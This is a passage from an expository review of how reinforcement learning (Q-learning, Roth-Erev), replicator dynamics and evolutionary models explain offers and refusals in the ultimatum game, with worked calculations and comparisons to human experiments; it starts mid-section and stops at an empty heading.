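Zhong and colleagues then replaced the learning responder with fixed rules. When the responder refused anything below 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40. When the threshold rotated through 40, 50 and 60, it learned to offer 60, the best single offer. An offer of 60 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 40, while an offer of 50 succeeds two-thirds of the time and earns 33 on average. A proposer that remembered its place in the cycle could match each threshold and earn an average of 50. In these experiments, a selfish learner made generous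 offers because the researchers had programmed the responder to refuse lower ones.

In another experiment, both programs remembered the previous round and learned together. Within 2,000 rounds, offers settled at 55 or 56, slightly more than half. This generosity depended on memory and on a rule the programmers had built into the responder. After accepting an offer, the responder set its next threshold equal to that offer, so it refused any cut, and the proposer learned not to lower its offers.

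### Q-learners that keep the same partner

Zheng and colleagues left out any such rule and still obtained fair play. Their two programs start with random estimates, remember only the previous round, and choose among offers and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 of the sum. For most results, Zheng and colleagues ran the programs for 100 million rounds, measured their choices over the next 1,000, and averaged 100 runs.

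With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the programs chose 0.5 as both offer and threshold about 85% of the time. Nearly all the remaining choices were 0.3, so the average offer was about 0.47. Offers and thresholds of 0.8 almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues use the 85% figure as the baseline for their version with an added fairness reward.

Fair play depended on both the learning rate and the discount factor. Over most of the range, programs ended with low offers and low acceptance thresholds if they had a high learning rate, which makes recent results quickly override older ones, or a low discount factor, which gives future rewards little weight. Zheng and colleagues examined four combinations of the two settings more closely, with the exploration rate raised to 10%.

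| Learning rate | Discount factor | Where play ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5, otherwise 0.3 for both |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable, with fair deals, low deals and offers of 0.5 to responders who would have taken 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Thresholds of 0.3, with offers wandering among all three values |

### How the fair deals arise

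The programs go through two phases. In the first, which lasts about 60,000 rounds, they abandon choices that lead to failed deals. The small menu favours the even split. If both players choose at random, an offer of 0.3 earns the proposer 0.23 on average, an offer of 0.5 earns 0.33 and an offer of 0.8 earns 0.20. Responders first drop the threshold of 0.8, their worst choice, because it makes two deals in three fail. After that, an offer of 0.3 earns more than an even split only if more than 71% of thresholds are low enough to accept it.

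By the end of the first phase, nearly every deal succeeds. Three combinations remain: a fair offer with a fair threshold, a low offer with a low threshold, and a fair offer with a low threshold.

In the second phase, the combination of a fair offer and a low threshold does not last. The responder keeps reinforcing its low threshold because raising it to 0.5 would not increase its immediate reward. The proposer discovers by exploring that an offer of 0.3 is also accepted and earns it 0.7 instead of 0.5. Play therefore moves to low offers and low thresholds.

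From there, a responder that gives weight to future rewards may raise its threshold. If the proposer then offers half, both earn steady rewards and the fair deal becomes stable. If it doesn't, the responder earns nothing and returns to the low threshold, and the low deal becomes stable. Once the programs prefer either deal, exploration rarely changes that. The 85% figure is therefore mainly the share of runs that ended in fair deals, not how often a single player deals fairly.

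The responder's incentive is easy to calculate if the roles stay fixed, a variant in which Zheng and colleagues found similar results. As with the partner who switched from two coins to five, one refusal pays if the later gains outweigh the lost round. For a low offer of *l*, that means $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma) > l/(1-\gamma)$, or

$$\gamma > 2l$$

For a low offer of 0.3, the discount factor must exceed 0.6. At 0.9, the responder gains even if it has to refuse four times before the proposer gives in. The same condition helps explain the results when Zheng and colleagues changed the low offer but kept the discount factor at 0.9.

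| Low offer | Discount factor above which one refusal pays | Share of fair choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | Close to 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | About 80% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | About 50% |

Some low deals survive because refusals can be slow to change the proposer's estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, a proposer used to successful offers of 0.3 values that action at 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7, and values offering half at 5. A refusal pays nothing now, but if a fair deal follows, the future is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Zheng and colleagues use values like these to find when a single refusal makes the proposer switch. Here, the learning rate would have to exceed 0.8. With a rate of 0.1, the proposer's estimate falls below 5 only after 16 refusals in the same state, with no success in between. The responder has much less reason to refuse 16 times than to refuse once.

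### Does fairness need an outside cause?

Zheng and colleagues show in simulations that two selfish learners can reach even splits. They conclude that maximising long-run reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation, empathy or population structure. But each learner has a lasting partner who remembers the last round, and this outside condition works much as a reputation does.

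When the programs give little weight to later rounds, fair play disappears. This is the study's closest case to bargaining with strangers, where a refusal cannot improve later offers. The result therefore explains repeated bargaining, but not why people refuse money in a one-shot game.

Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, reach a similar conclusion without Q-learning. In their game, proposers can offer only a low share or half. Without repetition, low offers and low demands are evolutionarily stable, but fair ones are not. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players using another strategy cannot take over. When the same pair is likely to keep meeting, fairness can survive if proposers match the responder's last demand and responders always demand half.

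Repeated play allows fair splits, but also many other outcomes. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) proves that Q-learners with memory can come arbitrarily close to the payoffs of a wide class of equilibria of a repeated game. Which one they reach can depend on their starting estimates. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks with experience, so it does not directly apply to the programs of Zheng and colleagues, but it is a reason to doubt that maximising long-run reward leads specifically to an even split. Having only three choices probably helps favour that split. Half is the only option between 0.3 and 0.8, and its advantage largely vanishes when the low offer is 0.45. With more closely spaced choices, a proposer might lower its offer in steps too small to be worth resisting. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their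 discrete choices are a limitation.

The comparison with human refusals is also weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues report that responders would refuse offers below 20% about 80% of the time, in line with experiments. This figure comes from the share of responders whose threshold is above the low offer. Most of those responders are in runs where the proposer already offers half, so they seldom receive an offer they would refuse. Once play has settled on fair deals, exploration directly causes a failed deal in only about 0.7% of rounds, compared with a human refusal rate of about 16%. Each point on the supposed rejection curve also comes from programs trained with a different low offer, whereas a human rejection curve shows how one population responds to offers of every size.

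The time the programs need to learn is another difficulty. At one round a minute, the first phase alone would take 1,000 hours, and 100 million rounds would take about 190 years. The run was this long partly to make sure that play had settled, but the programs still moved between fair and low deals for up to about two million rounds. Human subjects often offer half the first time they play. If they bring this habit from everyday dealings, as Osborne suggests, they learned it before the experiment. A researcher could test this by training programs with lasting partners and then having them play strangers. If the account is right, the programs should continue to refuse low offers at first, then refuse them less as they gain experience.

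The experiment with a larger population is inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues placed 50 players in a ring, each bargaining with two neighbours, and again found fair play more than 80% of the time. But each player kept separate Q-tables for each neighbour. If the remembered states were separate too, nothing a player learned from one neighbour could affect its play with the other, and the ring was equivalent to 50 independent two-player games.

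*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more demanding design by Wu and colleagues (2025). Players on a two-dimensional grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold, so they are not confined to three values. Fairness was higher than when players copied successful neighbours. It generally rose when learners valued both past experience and future reward, and it also rose when the two settings controlling adjustment size were out of balance. This makes it less likely that the three-option menu alone explains the fairness, although players on a grid still keep the same neighbours.

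There is some evidence that the prospect of future dealings affects how people play. The 2026 review cites a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand money to another, who may return some of it. Experienced players trusted much less when they knew which round would be the last than when the game could always continue. This supports a forward-looking account of repeated play but does not explain why people refuse offers from strangers. The review also concedes that other learning models may reproduce the same behaviour and that researchers have done little to test the basic principles of reinforcement learning directly on people.

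## Slow learning as an explanation of rejection

A program that learns only from money eventually learns to accept almost any offer from a stranger, but slowly. Roth and Erev used this to explain why people refuse offers. On their account, people also learn from what they earn, and experimenters observe them long before they have finished learning. The rational prediction may describe how people would play once they had finished, but ten rounds in a laboratory cover only an earlier stage, which can last a very long time.

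For this to work, responders have to learn to accept low offers more slowly than proposers learn to stop making them.

### A rule that adds up winnings

In Roth and Erev's model, each player keeps a number, called a propensity, for every strategy. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy just played and leaves the others alone. The chance of playing a strategy next time is its share of the total:

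$$q_k(t+1) = q_k(t) + x, \qquad p_k(t) = \frac{q_k(t)}{\sum_j q_j(t)}$$

Here $q_k$ is the propensity of strategy *k*, *x* is the payoff it has just earned, and $p_k$ is the probability of playing it.

Roth and Erev chose the rule because it matches two old findings about learning in people and animals. Choices that have turned out well become more likely, and learning is fast at first and then slows down. Learning slows under the rule because the total keeps growing, so each new payoff is a smaller part of it.

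Laslier and Walliser's convergence proof uses much the same rule, except that the responder keeps separate totals for accepting and refusing each offer. In Roth and Erev's version, the responder credits its winnings to the threshold it used. If it accepts five coins while using a threshold of four, it becomes more likely to use that threshold again, but it learns nothing about offers of one or two.

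The simplified game has ten coins, with offers and thresholds from one to nine. The propensities initially sum to 10. If they are equal, each is 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.11, and each strategy has an 11% chance of being played.

If a responder with a threshold of one accepts an offer of one coin, the propensity for that threshold rises to 2.11 and the total to 11, so the probability of using it again rises to about 19%. If a proposer offers five coins and keeps five, the propensity for that offer rises from 1.11 to 6.11 and the total to 15, so the probability of offering five again rises to about 41%. If the responder refuses an offer of one coin, the proposer's propensity for that offer does not change, and the probability of making it again stays at 11%.

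### Why proposers learn first

The difference between 19% and 41% partly explains why proposers abandon low offers before responders learn to accept them. How much each player loses by making a mistake matters even more. If every offer and threshold is equally likely at the start, the average earnings per round are as follows.

| Coins | Proposer who offers this amount | Responder with this threshold |
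|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

A proposer who offers one coin earns 64% less than one who offers five, because eight responders in nine refuse it. A responder who insists on three coins earns only 7% less than one who accepts any offer. Proposers therefore have a much stronger reason to change their behaviour than responders do.

The process then reinforces itself. As low offers become rare, the responder loses less and less by keeping a high threshold. The responder therefore has little reason to lower the threshold, and the proposer has no reason to test it.

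### Two games where the extreme prediction works

A learning model that kept play away from the rational prediction in every game would explain very little. Roth and Erev therefore applied the same rule to two other games in which a rational player is predicted to get almost everything.

In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for an object that is worth the same to each of them and nothing to the seller. The seller can accept or refuse the highest bid. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, competition drives the price up to the object's full value, or one step below it. Roth and colleagues ran this game in the same four countries as their ultimatum game. By the tenth round, from almost 40% to over 70% of bids were at the highest possible prices, and no seller ever refused.

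The learning programs also reached the top price, though more slowly. After ten rounds, between 8% and 38% of their bids were at that price, depending on which country's opening bids they started from. After 100 rounds, the top price was the most common bid in every simulation. A buyer who bids less than the others earns nothing, so low bids receive no reinforcement.

The best-shot game is a closer comparison because it has only two players. The first player chooses how many units of a shared good to provide, and the second sees this choice before making their own. Both benefit from the larger of the two amounts, and each pays 82 cents for every unit they provide themselves. Four units are worth $3.70 to each player and cost $3.28. If the first player provides nothing, the second does best by providing four, so the first earns $3.70 and the second 42 cents.

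People learned to play this split even though it is almost nine to one. Prasnikar and Roth, whose data Roth and Erev used, had subjects play ten rounds with changing partners. When both players knew each other's payoffs, every first player had learned to provide nothing before the tenth round. When they knew only their own payoffs, play moved in the same direction more slowly. The programs started from the choices people made in the first two rounds and showed the same difference. After ten rounds, their first players provided nothing about 80% of the time with full information and just over 50% with partial information.

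A simple calculation shows why the two games differ. In the best-shot game, a first player who provides four units earns at most 42 cents. Providing nothing earns more on average if the second player responds with four units more than 11% of the time (0.42 ÷ 3.70). In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer of five coins is sure to be accepted earns more by offering one only if responders accept it more than 56% of the time. A large minority of stubborn responders can therefore make low offers unprofitable, while a few stubborn second players in the best-shot game cannot make providing nothing unprofitable.

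These results count against the idea that people insist on fair shares whatever the game. They do not show that people care only about money, because some second players may have wanted to protest by providing nothing but found it too costly, since that leaves both players with nothing.

### Where the ultimatum simulations end up

Roth and Erev tried three versions of the rule. In the cutoff version, the learner permanently drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. In the experimentation version, 5% of each payoff goes to neighbouring strategies, so that they keep some chance of being chosen. The forgetting version reduces every propensity by 0.1% after each round, which prevents learning from slowing to a stop.

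They ran each version 100 times from random starting propensities. The table shows in how many simulations each offer was the most common after 100,000 rounds.

| Most common offer | Cutoff version | Experimentation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 2 | 17 | 80 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 |

With a cutoff, most simulations stayed far from an offer of one coin, and some settled on offers that were not part of a Nash equilibrium. In one, the proposer had already lost the strategy of offering two coins, so it always offered four, although the responder would very probably have accepted two. With forgetting, nearly all simulations were close to the rational prediction, and all five that Roth and Erev continued to a million rounds reached it. Yet the versions behaved similarly for roughly the first 10,000 rounds, which is far more rounds than any experiment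 with people has had.

An artificial player built this way therefore resembles people only for part of its training. Its designer has to report how many rounds it has played, because the version with forgetting would eventually lose the behaviour it was built to reproduce.

The outcome also depends on the players' starting propensities, which Roth and Erev estimated from the first two rounds in each of the four countries. They then simulated ten proposers and ten responders who kept changing partners, as the human subjects had. These are the results for the cutoff version.

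| Starting data | Average offer after 10 rounds | Average offer after 1,000 rounds | Simulations whose most common offer was below 5 after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 4.5 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Japan | 4.9 | 4.7 | 13% |
| United States | 4.9 | 4.5 | 9% |
| Slovenia | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% |

The model correctly placed Israel and Slovenia at opposite ends of the ranking, without assuming that people in different countries learn differently. It was less successful for Japan, where the most common human offers had fallen below half by the tenth round, while in the simulations this usually took more than 600 rounds, if it happened at all. The model is therefore better at ranking the countries than at predicting how fast offers change in each one.

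The speed of learning also depends on the starting total, which nobody can observe. If players divided 100 coins and the starting total stayed at 10, one successful even split would raise the probability of repeating it from 11% to 85%. Roth and Erev tried a starting total of 100 for the original game and found slower early learning but no other obvious difference. Still, people offer similar shares of $10 and $100, so a program using this rule needs a starting total that grows with the stakes.

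Adding up winnings can also make offers look fair for a reason that has nothing to do with refusals. Vriend (1996), in *Does Reasoning Enhance Learning?*, considered a proposer who can reason that if a responder accepts three coins, they would also have accepted four. The proposer therefore credits every higher offer with what it would have earned. Suppose the responder accepts everything and the proposer tries each offer from 0 to 10 once. Without the reasoning, an offer of *x* collects a credit of 10 − *x*, and zero comes out best. With it, the credit is

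$$r(x) = (x+1)(10-x)$$

because an offer of *x* earns credit from every offer up to *x*. Offers of four and five each collect 30, while an offer of zero collects only 10. If the proposer divided each total by the number of times it had credited that offer, zero would win again. A designer whose program makes generous offers should check whether it averages its rewards or only adds them up.

### Learning in a noisy population

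Gale and colleagues reached a similar explanation without modelling individual learning in detail. Their model has one large population of proposers and another of responders, who divide 40 units between them. A strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the average for its population, and less common if it earns less. Biologists call this process replicator dynamics.

On its own, the process can wipe out low offers and so remove any reason for responders to accept them. A critic could say that the result depends on low offers vanishing completely. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise, which keeps every strategy in use. For proposers, the equation is

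$$\dot x_i = (1-\delta_P)\,x_i\,(\pi_i-\bar\pi) + \delta_P\,(\theta_i - x_i)$$

- $x_i$ is the share of proposers who offer *i* units, and $\dot x_i$ is how fast that share is changing.
- $\pi_i$ is what the offer earns on average, and $\bar\pi$ is the average over all proposers.
- $\delta_P$ is the noise level, the share of proposers who mistake the game for another one when they learn.
- $\theta_i$ is the share of those confused proposers who offer *i*. In the main calculations all 40 offers are equally likely, so it is 1/40.

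Responders follow the same kind of equation, with their own noise level, $\delta_R$. The table gives the offer proposers settled on when the proposers' noise level was 0.01 and all strategies started out equally common.

| Noise among responders | Settled offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 1 |

The settled offer depends mainly on the ratio between the two noise levels. When both are 0.001, the offer is still 7, and when the responders' noise is ten times that, it is again 9. If responders are much less noisy than proposers, the population reaches the subgame-perfect offer of 1.

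The noise has opposite effects in the two populations. Confused proposers keep making low offers, which teaches responders to accept them, while confused responders keep reintroducing high thresholds, which makes low offers risky. The second effect is stronger when responders are noisy enough.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier, because people take less care when little is at stake. They let each population's noise fall as the gap between its best and worst strategies grows. At an offer of 9, a proposer stands to lose 31 units and a responder only 9. In one calculation, this rule made responders about three times as noisy as proposers, and the offer stayed at 9, as it did for all 16 combinations of settings they report.

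### How few refusals remain

Once play settles in this model, responders refuse almost no offers. Many would turn down a low offer, but proposers have learned not to make one. This is a serious gap in an account of human behaviour, since people refuse about 16% of offers.

A smaller version of the game shows how large the gap is. The proposer has four units to divide and offers the responder either two or one. Responders always accept two, and a share *y* of them also accept one. Offering one therefore earns the proposer 3*y* on average, and offering two earns 2, so proposers prefer the even split when *y* is below two-thirds.

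Noise pulls responders towards *y* = ½, while the few low offers that remain pull them towards accepting. When noise is small, the two forces balance near universal fair offers if

$$\frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}$$

For *y* between one-half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is never less than about 5.8. If the noise among responders is less than 5.8 times the noise among proposers, no balance exists and play goes to the low offer. (The full game is more forgiving, since equal noise already supports an offer of 7.)

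With noise levels of 0.1% for proposers and 1% for responders, the stable solution is *y* ≈ 0.53, so responders refuse 47% of low offers. That rate seems human-like, but only about 0.12% of offers are low. Responders therefore refuse about 0.06% of all offers, a rate more than 200 times too low to match human behaviour.

Gale and colleagues treat laboratory refusals as a sign that play has not settled yet. In their model, offers quickly approach 7 to 9 in every case, even when they later drift down to 1. They caution against treating an offer of a little over 20% as the model's main result, because the settled offer falls if confused responders choose thresholds near zero more often and rises if they choose somewhat higher ones. It also depends on the starting point. When all responders start with a threshold of five, the population ends with an offer of five. The firm result is that learning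 may not reach the subgame-perfect equilibrium within any reasonable time.

Carpenter and Matthews (2005), in *No Switchbacks*, found that people play less fairly than the model's fair equilibrium implies. In one interpretation of replicator dynamics, a player who earns less than they hoped for copies the strategy of someone chosen at random, which may be the strategy they just gave up. Carpenter and Matthews changed this learning rule so that disappointed players must switch to a different strategy.

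They apply this to the four-unit game, with proposers hoping for anything from 0 to 3 units and responders for anything from 0 to 2. Play settles with half of proposers making fair offers and responders accepting two-thirds of unfair ones. One offer in six (about 17%) is therefore rejected. This is close to the human average, but the match may be a coincidence because human proposers usually have more than two choices. In eight sessions of 20 rounds with 96 students, this rule predicted play better than the standard one.

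In this version, refusals persist because dissatisfied people never stop switching strategies. A responder who accepts one unit but had hoped for more must refuse next time, even though refusing pays nothing. The rule differs somewhat from learning what pays, and its predictions depend on how much people hope to earn. If they hope for enough, both populations end up split evenly between their two strategies.

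### Do responders learn to accept low offers?

Experiments can test most of what the accounts above claim about responders. If refusals are mistakes that experience corrects, people should refuse low offers less often as they play more, at least while they still receive such offers. Extra practice should speed up this decline.

Roth and Erev's rule makes a more detailed prediction. Suppose thresholds from one to nine coins are equally common at first and every proposer offers five. Responders earn nothing when they use thresholds above five, so those thresholds gradually disappear and acceptance of five coins rises from 56% towards 100%. Their disappearance also lowers the chance that a responder would refuse an unusual offer of two coins, from 78% towards 60%. Individual responders may drift either way, but on average they should become more willing to accept both offers.

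*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. With experience, responders accepted high offers more often, as slow learning predicts, but they also rejected low offers more often, the opposite of what it predicts. This is the most damaging evidence against slow learning as a general explanation, because it comes from several experiments and concerns the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain.

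They also found that a responder was less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. A program that learns about each offer separately would not do this, but one that reinforces thresholds might. Accepting a large offer can strengthen a high threshold, while accepting a small one can strengthen only a low threshold. This finding is therefore weaker evidence against payoff learning than the first. Cooper and Dutcher compared several kinds of model and concluded that reciprocity fitted the data best. People may judge how kind an offer is by what others have offered them.

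Responders do seem to learn to accept more often when the stakes are high and low offers are common. In most experiments low offers are rare, so any such learning is hard to see. There is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary experience does not remove refusals than that no amount of experience could.

### Watching other players

In *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, Duffy and Feltovich gave the learning model a harder test by using it to make predictions before running their experiment. They extended Roth and Erev's rule so that after each round players also learn from one other pair's result, which gets half the weight of their own. In the simulations, seeing another pair's result moved ultimatum offers further from the rational prediction and best-shot play closer to it.

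They then had students play 40 rounds of the ultimatum game for $10, with changing partners. In half the sessions, players could see the result of one other pair.

| | Average offer, rounds 1–5 | Average offer, rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Own result only | $3.91 | $3.64 |
| Own result and another pair's | $4.15 | $4.73 |

The ultimatum prediction was right, with a statistically significant difference between the two conditions by the last ten rounds. Proposers used what they saw. Of those whose own $4 offer had been accepted, 82% offered $4 or less again if they had seen another such offer accepted, compared with 42% if they had seen one rejected.

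Responders fit the theory less well. When players saw only their own results, acceptance of $3 offers rose from a little over half in the first five rounds to more than 80% in the last 30. Slow learning predicts this rise, but in a regression on individual choices the upward trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. When players could also see another pair's results, acceptance tended to fall over time relative to the first condition. A responder learning only from money should have become more willing to accept after seeing others earn money by accepting. Duffy and Feltovich point out that more players saw each rejection in these sessions, so responders may have rejected offers in order to build a reputation for toughness.

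In the 30-round best-shot game, first players' average contributions fell from between three and four units to about one. Observation made no clear difference, contrary to the simulations. Second players whose partner contributed nothing provided about three units at first and slightly less later, although four would have earned them the most. The learning model predicted slow progress towards four, so it does not fully explain second players' behaviour even in the game it explains best.

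### Low thresholds appear at the end

A longer experiment gives some idea of what responders already know. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students play 100 rounds. Proposers offered part of ten points while responders set acceptance thresholds, and both players saw the offer and the threshold after each round. Each group had four proposers and four responders, who were randomly paired in each round.

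About 60% of choices were consistent with an equal split at the start, and this share rose over the first half of the experiment. The average offer was 4.97 points and the average threshold 4.79, both much higher than usual. All the students had taken part in an ultimatum experiment before, so it is hard to attribute the rejections to unfamiliarity with the game.

Avrahami and colleagues calculated how much reason each player had to regret their last choice. A proposer whose offer failed could regret the points a higher offer would have earned, and one who offered more than the threshold could regret the excess. Among players who ever changed their choice, the average correlation between this regret and the next change was just over 0.5 for proposers and just under 0.3 for responders. Proposers therefore followed their payoffs more closely than responders did, which fits Roth and Erev's account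 of who adjusts first. Part of the difference may come from the definition of regret, since proposers had more kinds of outcome to regret.

In the last few rounds, responders lowered their thresholds sharply, though few proposers took advantage of this. Learning from past payoffs cannot easily explain the drop, because Roth and Erev's rule does not depend on how many rounds are left. The responders seem to have understood all along that accepting a low offer pays more than refusing it, and to have refused for as long as a refusal might influence future offers. Each responder met the same four proposers about 25 times on average, so the game was not fully one-shot.

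Reputation cannot explain every responder's behaviour either. Of the 64 responders, 21 insisted on an equal share in every round, including the last, when being tough could no longer earn them money. They may have cared about fairness, or not bothered to reconsider when nearly all offers were equal.

### What learning from payoffs leaves out

Payoff learning is best supported as an explanation of how proposers change their offers. It explains why they move away from offers that are rejected, why small differences between groups can persist or grow, and why people approach an extreme outcome in some games but not in the ultimatum game. It explains much less about why responders reject offers in the first place.

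Responders already refused about a quarter of the offers in the first two rounds of the four-country experiment. Roth and Erev's simulations start from these refusals, so they cannot explain them. With random starting propensities, the programs also refuse many offers, but only because random thresholds are often high. If all thresholds started out equally common, the programs would refuse five coins out of ten 44% of the time, more often than people do.

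The explanation has the same gap in the dictator game, because learning from payoffs would push gifts steadily towards zero. People who play once and give a quarter of the money have had no chance to learn in the experiment, so their generosity, like the refusals, has to be part of the starting propensities.

Gale and colleagues suggest, as Osborne does, that players bring these habits from everyday bargaining, where people can often refuse a poor offer and look for a better one elsewhere. They compare refusals in the laboratory to tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again, which most people do because it is the custom.

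They are also sceptical of people's own explanations. In a different bargaining experiment by Binmore and others, the early rounds steered players towards different outcomes, and players later tended to describe the outcome they had reached as fair. If people's ideas of fairness follow from what they have learned to do, a model that assumes a fixed taste for equal shares may reverse cause and effect. But those players learned their idea of fairness within one session, while players in the ultimatum game keep refusing offers over many rounds, even though refusing earns them nothing. Such a persistent habit needs an explanation of how it spread and what sustained it before the experiment.

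## Evolutionary models in which refusing low offers pays

Refusing a low offer costs the responder money. If people copy whoever earns the most, the habit should die out unless it brings some hidden benefit or chance sustains it. Evolutionary models test both explanations by letting strategies that earn more spread through inheritance or imitation. Each player in these models has an offer *p* and an acceptance threshold *q*, both measured as shares of the sum.

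### Without information, offers and thresholds fall

Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players who each met every other player in both roles. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited their offer and their threshold, the lowest offer they would accept, with small random changes. From a random start, the average offer and threshold fell close to zero. Refusing an offer forfeits money, so low thresholds spread, and then proposers who offer less earn more. The averages stay slightly above zero because mutation keeps producing responders who demand a little.

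When each player had to use the same number as both their offer and their acceptance threshold, offers rose instead to about half. Suppose everyone's number is close to two coins out of ten. A player who raises it slightly gains eight coins from one more partner who accepts, but loses two by refusing one more partner's offer. Raising the number keeps increasing the player's earnings until the gain and the loss are equal, at five coins. But Ichinose and Sayama (2014) point out in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* that people's offers and thresholds typically differ, so this restriction is unrealistic.

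### A reputation for accepting little

In the model in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), proposers sometimes learn which offers a responder has accepted from others. These players never need to meet the same partner twice, unlike the Q-learners that remembered a fixed partner.

Suppose proposers usually offer four coins out of ten, but one of them tries offering a single coin. The responder will later meet *n* other proposers. If the responder accepts, each of these proposers hears about it with probability *k* and offers only one coin. Otherwise they offer four. The responder's total earnings are

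$$\text{accept: } 1 + n(4-3k) \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 4n$$

Refusing a low offer earns the responder more than accepting it if 3*kn* is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of later games and *k* is the fraction of later proposers who hear of the responder's choice. With ten later games, more than one proposer in 30 must hear of it. If one in five does, accepting earns 35 coins in total and refusing earns 40, because the responder gives up one coin now and gets six more later.

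Refusing low offers pays here only because the usual offer is already four coins. In the model of Nowak and colleagues, a proposer offers their usual amount or the lowest amount they know the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. A responder known for refusing low offers can therefore avoid getting less than the proposer's usual offer, but cannot get more. If everyone usually offers one coin, refusing it earns nothing now or later.

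A simplified version with one high and one low offer shows why information matters. Money-maximisers make low offers and accept them, fair players offer high and refuse low offers, and soft players offer high but accept low offers. Without information, soft players earn as much as fair players while everyone offers high, so they can become common by chance and let money-maximisers take over. With information, soft players receive slightly less than fair players, even from generous proposers, so they no longer spread.

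Fair players still spread only if enough of them are present at the start. If the two possible offers are four coins and one, and generous proposers give soft players three on average, fair players displace money-maximisers only when they start as more than 30% of the two groups combined. Nowak and colleagues add that random disturbances favour the fair outcome in the long run, because more starting points lead to it than to the money-maximising one.

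In the full simulation, 100 players each played about 50 games in each role per generation. Proposers occasionally tried a slightly lower offer to find out who would take it. When nobody heard about accepted offers, the average offer and the average acceptance threshold ended up near zero. As more players heard about them, both averages approached half the sum, with thresholds just below offers.

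The even split partly reflects another assumption, that nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues explain that without this cap, perfect information would push offers towards the whole sum, because the responder would in effect set the terms. The model is therefore better at explaining why refusing low offers can be profitable than why people settle near half.

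Ichinose and Sayama also object that proposers may avoid responders known to demand a lot. In the example where the news reaches one proposer in five, a responder who lost two of the ten later games because of the refusal would earn 32 coins, less than the 35 from accepting.

### Fairness from weak selection and random variation

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, proposed an explanation of fairness that does not depend on reputation. In their simulations, 100 players all play each other. At each step, one randomly chosen player copies another's strategy. The chance of copying a particular player is proportional to $e^{w\pi}$, where $\pi$ is that player's average payoff and $w$ is the intensity of selection. With probability $u$, the player instead picks a new offer and threshold at random. This mutation could represent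 a genetic change, experimentation or a mistake in copying.

If one player earns 1 and another earns 0.5, others are 148 times as likely to copy the first as the second when the selection strength *w* is 10. The ratio falls to 1.6 at *w* = 1 and 1.05 at *w* = 0.1. When selection is weak, behaviour that lowers a player's earnings can therefore spread by luck.

Refusing a low offer also hurts the proposer more than the responder, which can help refusal spread. Suppose a fair player offers and demands four coins, while a low offerer offers and demands two. When they play each other once in each role, the low offerer accepts four coins but the fair player refuses two, so the fair player earns six coins in total and the low offerer earns four. Two players of the same type earn ten each. A lone fair player among low offerers therefore does badly, but fair players earn more than low offerers once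 they exceed 40% of the population. Under weak selection, their share can rise past 40% by chance.

When mutation is rare, there are seldom more than two strategies in the population at once, so these pairwise contests decide which does best. A higher demand beats more rivals but by a smaller margin, and the most common strategy is to offer and demand one third. When mutation is frequent, many strategies coexist, and it is best to offer half and accept anything. For a population of size *N* under very weak selection, the most common strategy when *Nu* is greater than 1 is

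$$p = \frac{1+Nu}{4+2Nu}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2+Nu}$$

| *Nu* | Most common offer | Threshold that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 38% | 25% |
| 4 | 42% | 17% |
| 10 | 46% | 8% |

In this limit, frequent mutation makes offers more generous but does not explain refusals, since the acceptance threshold falls. Because selection is very weak, the most common strategy is also only slightly more common than the others.

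With stronger selection, many simulations had average offers of 30–50% and average thresholds of 20–35%, which Rand and colleagues give as the typical human ranges. But simulated offers varied more than human ones and sometimes exceeded 50%, which is rare in most experiments.

Rand and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 140 people played for 40 cents. Their theory predicts that people will offer and demand more if they find it hard to tell who is successful, because this weakens selection. If the people around them behave inconsistently, which corresponds to more mutation, they should offer more but not demand more. Answers to two survey questions fitted both predictions. This support is weak because one question, about how accurate first impressions are, measures mutation very indirectly, and people who answer differently may also differ in other ways that affect their offers.

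### What noise leaves unexplained

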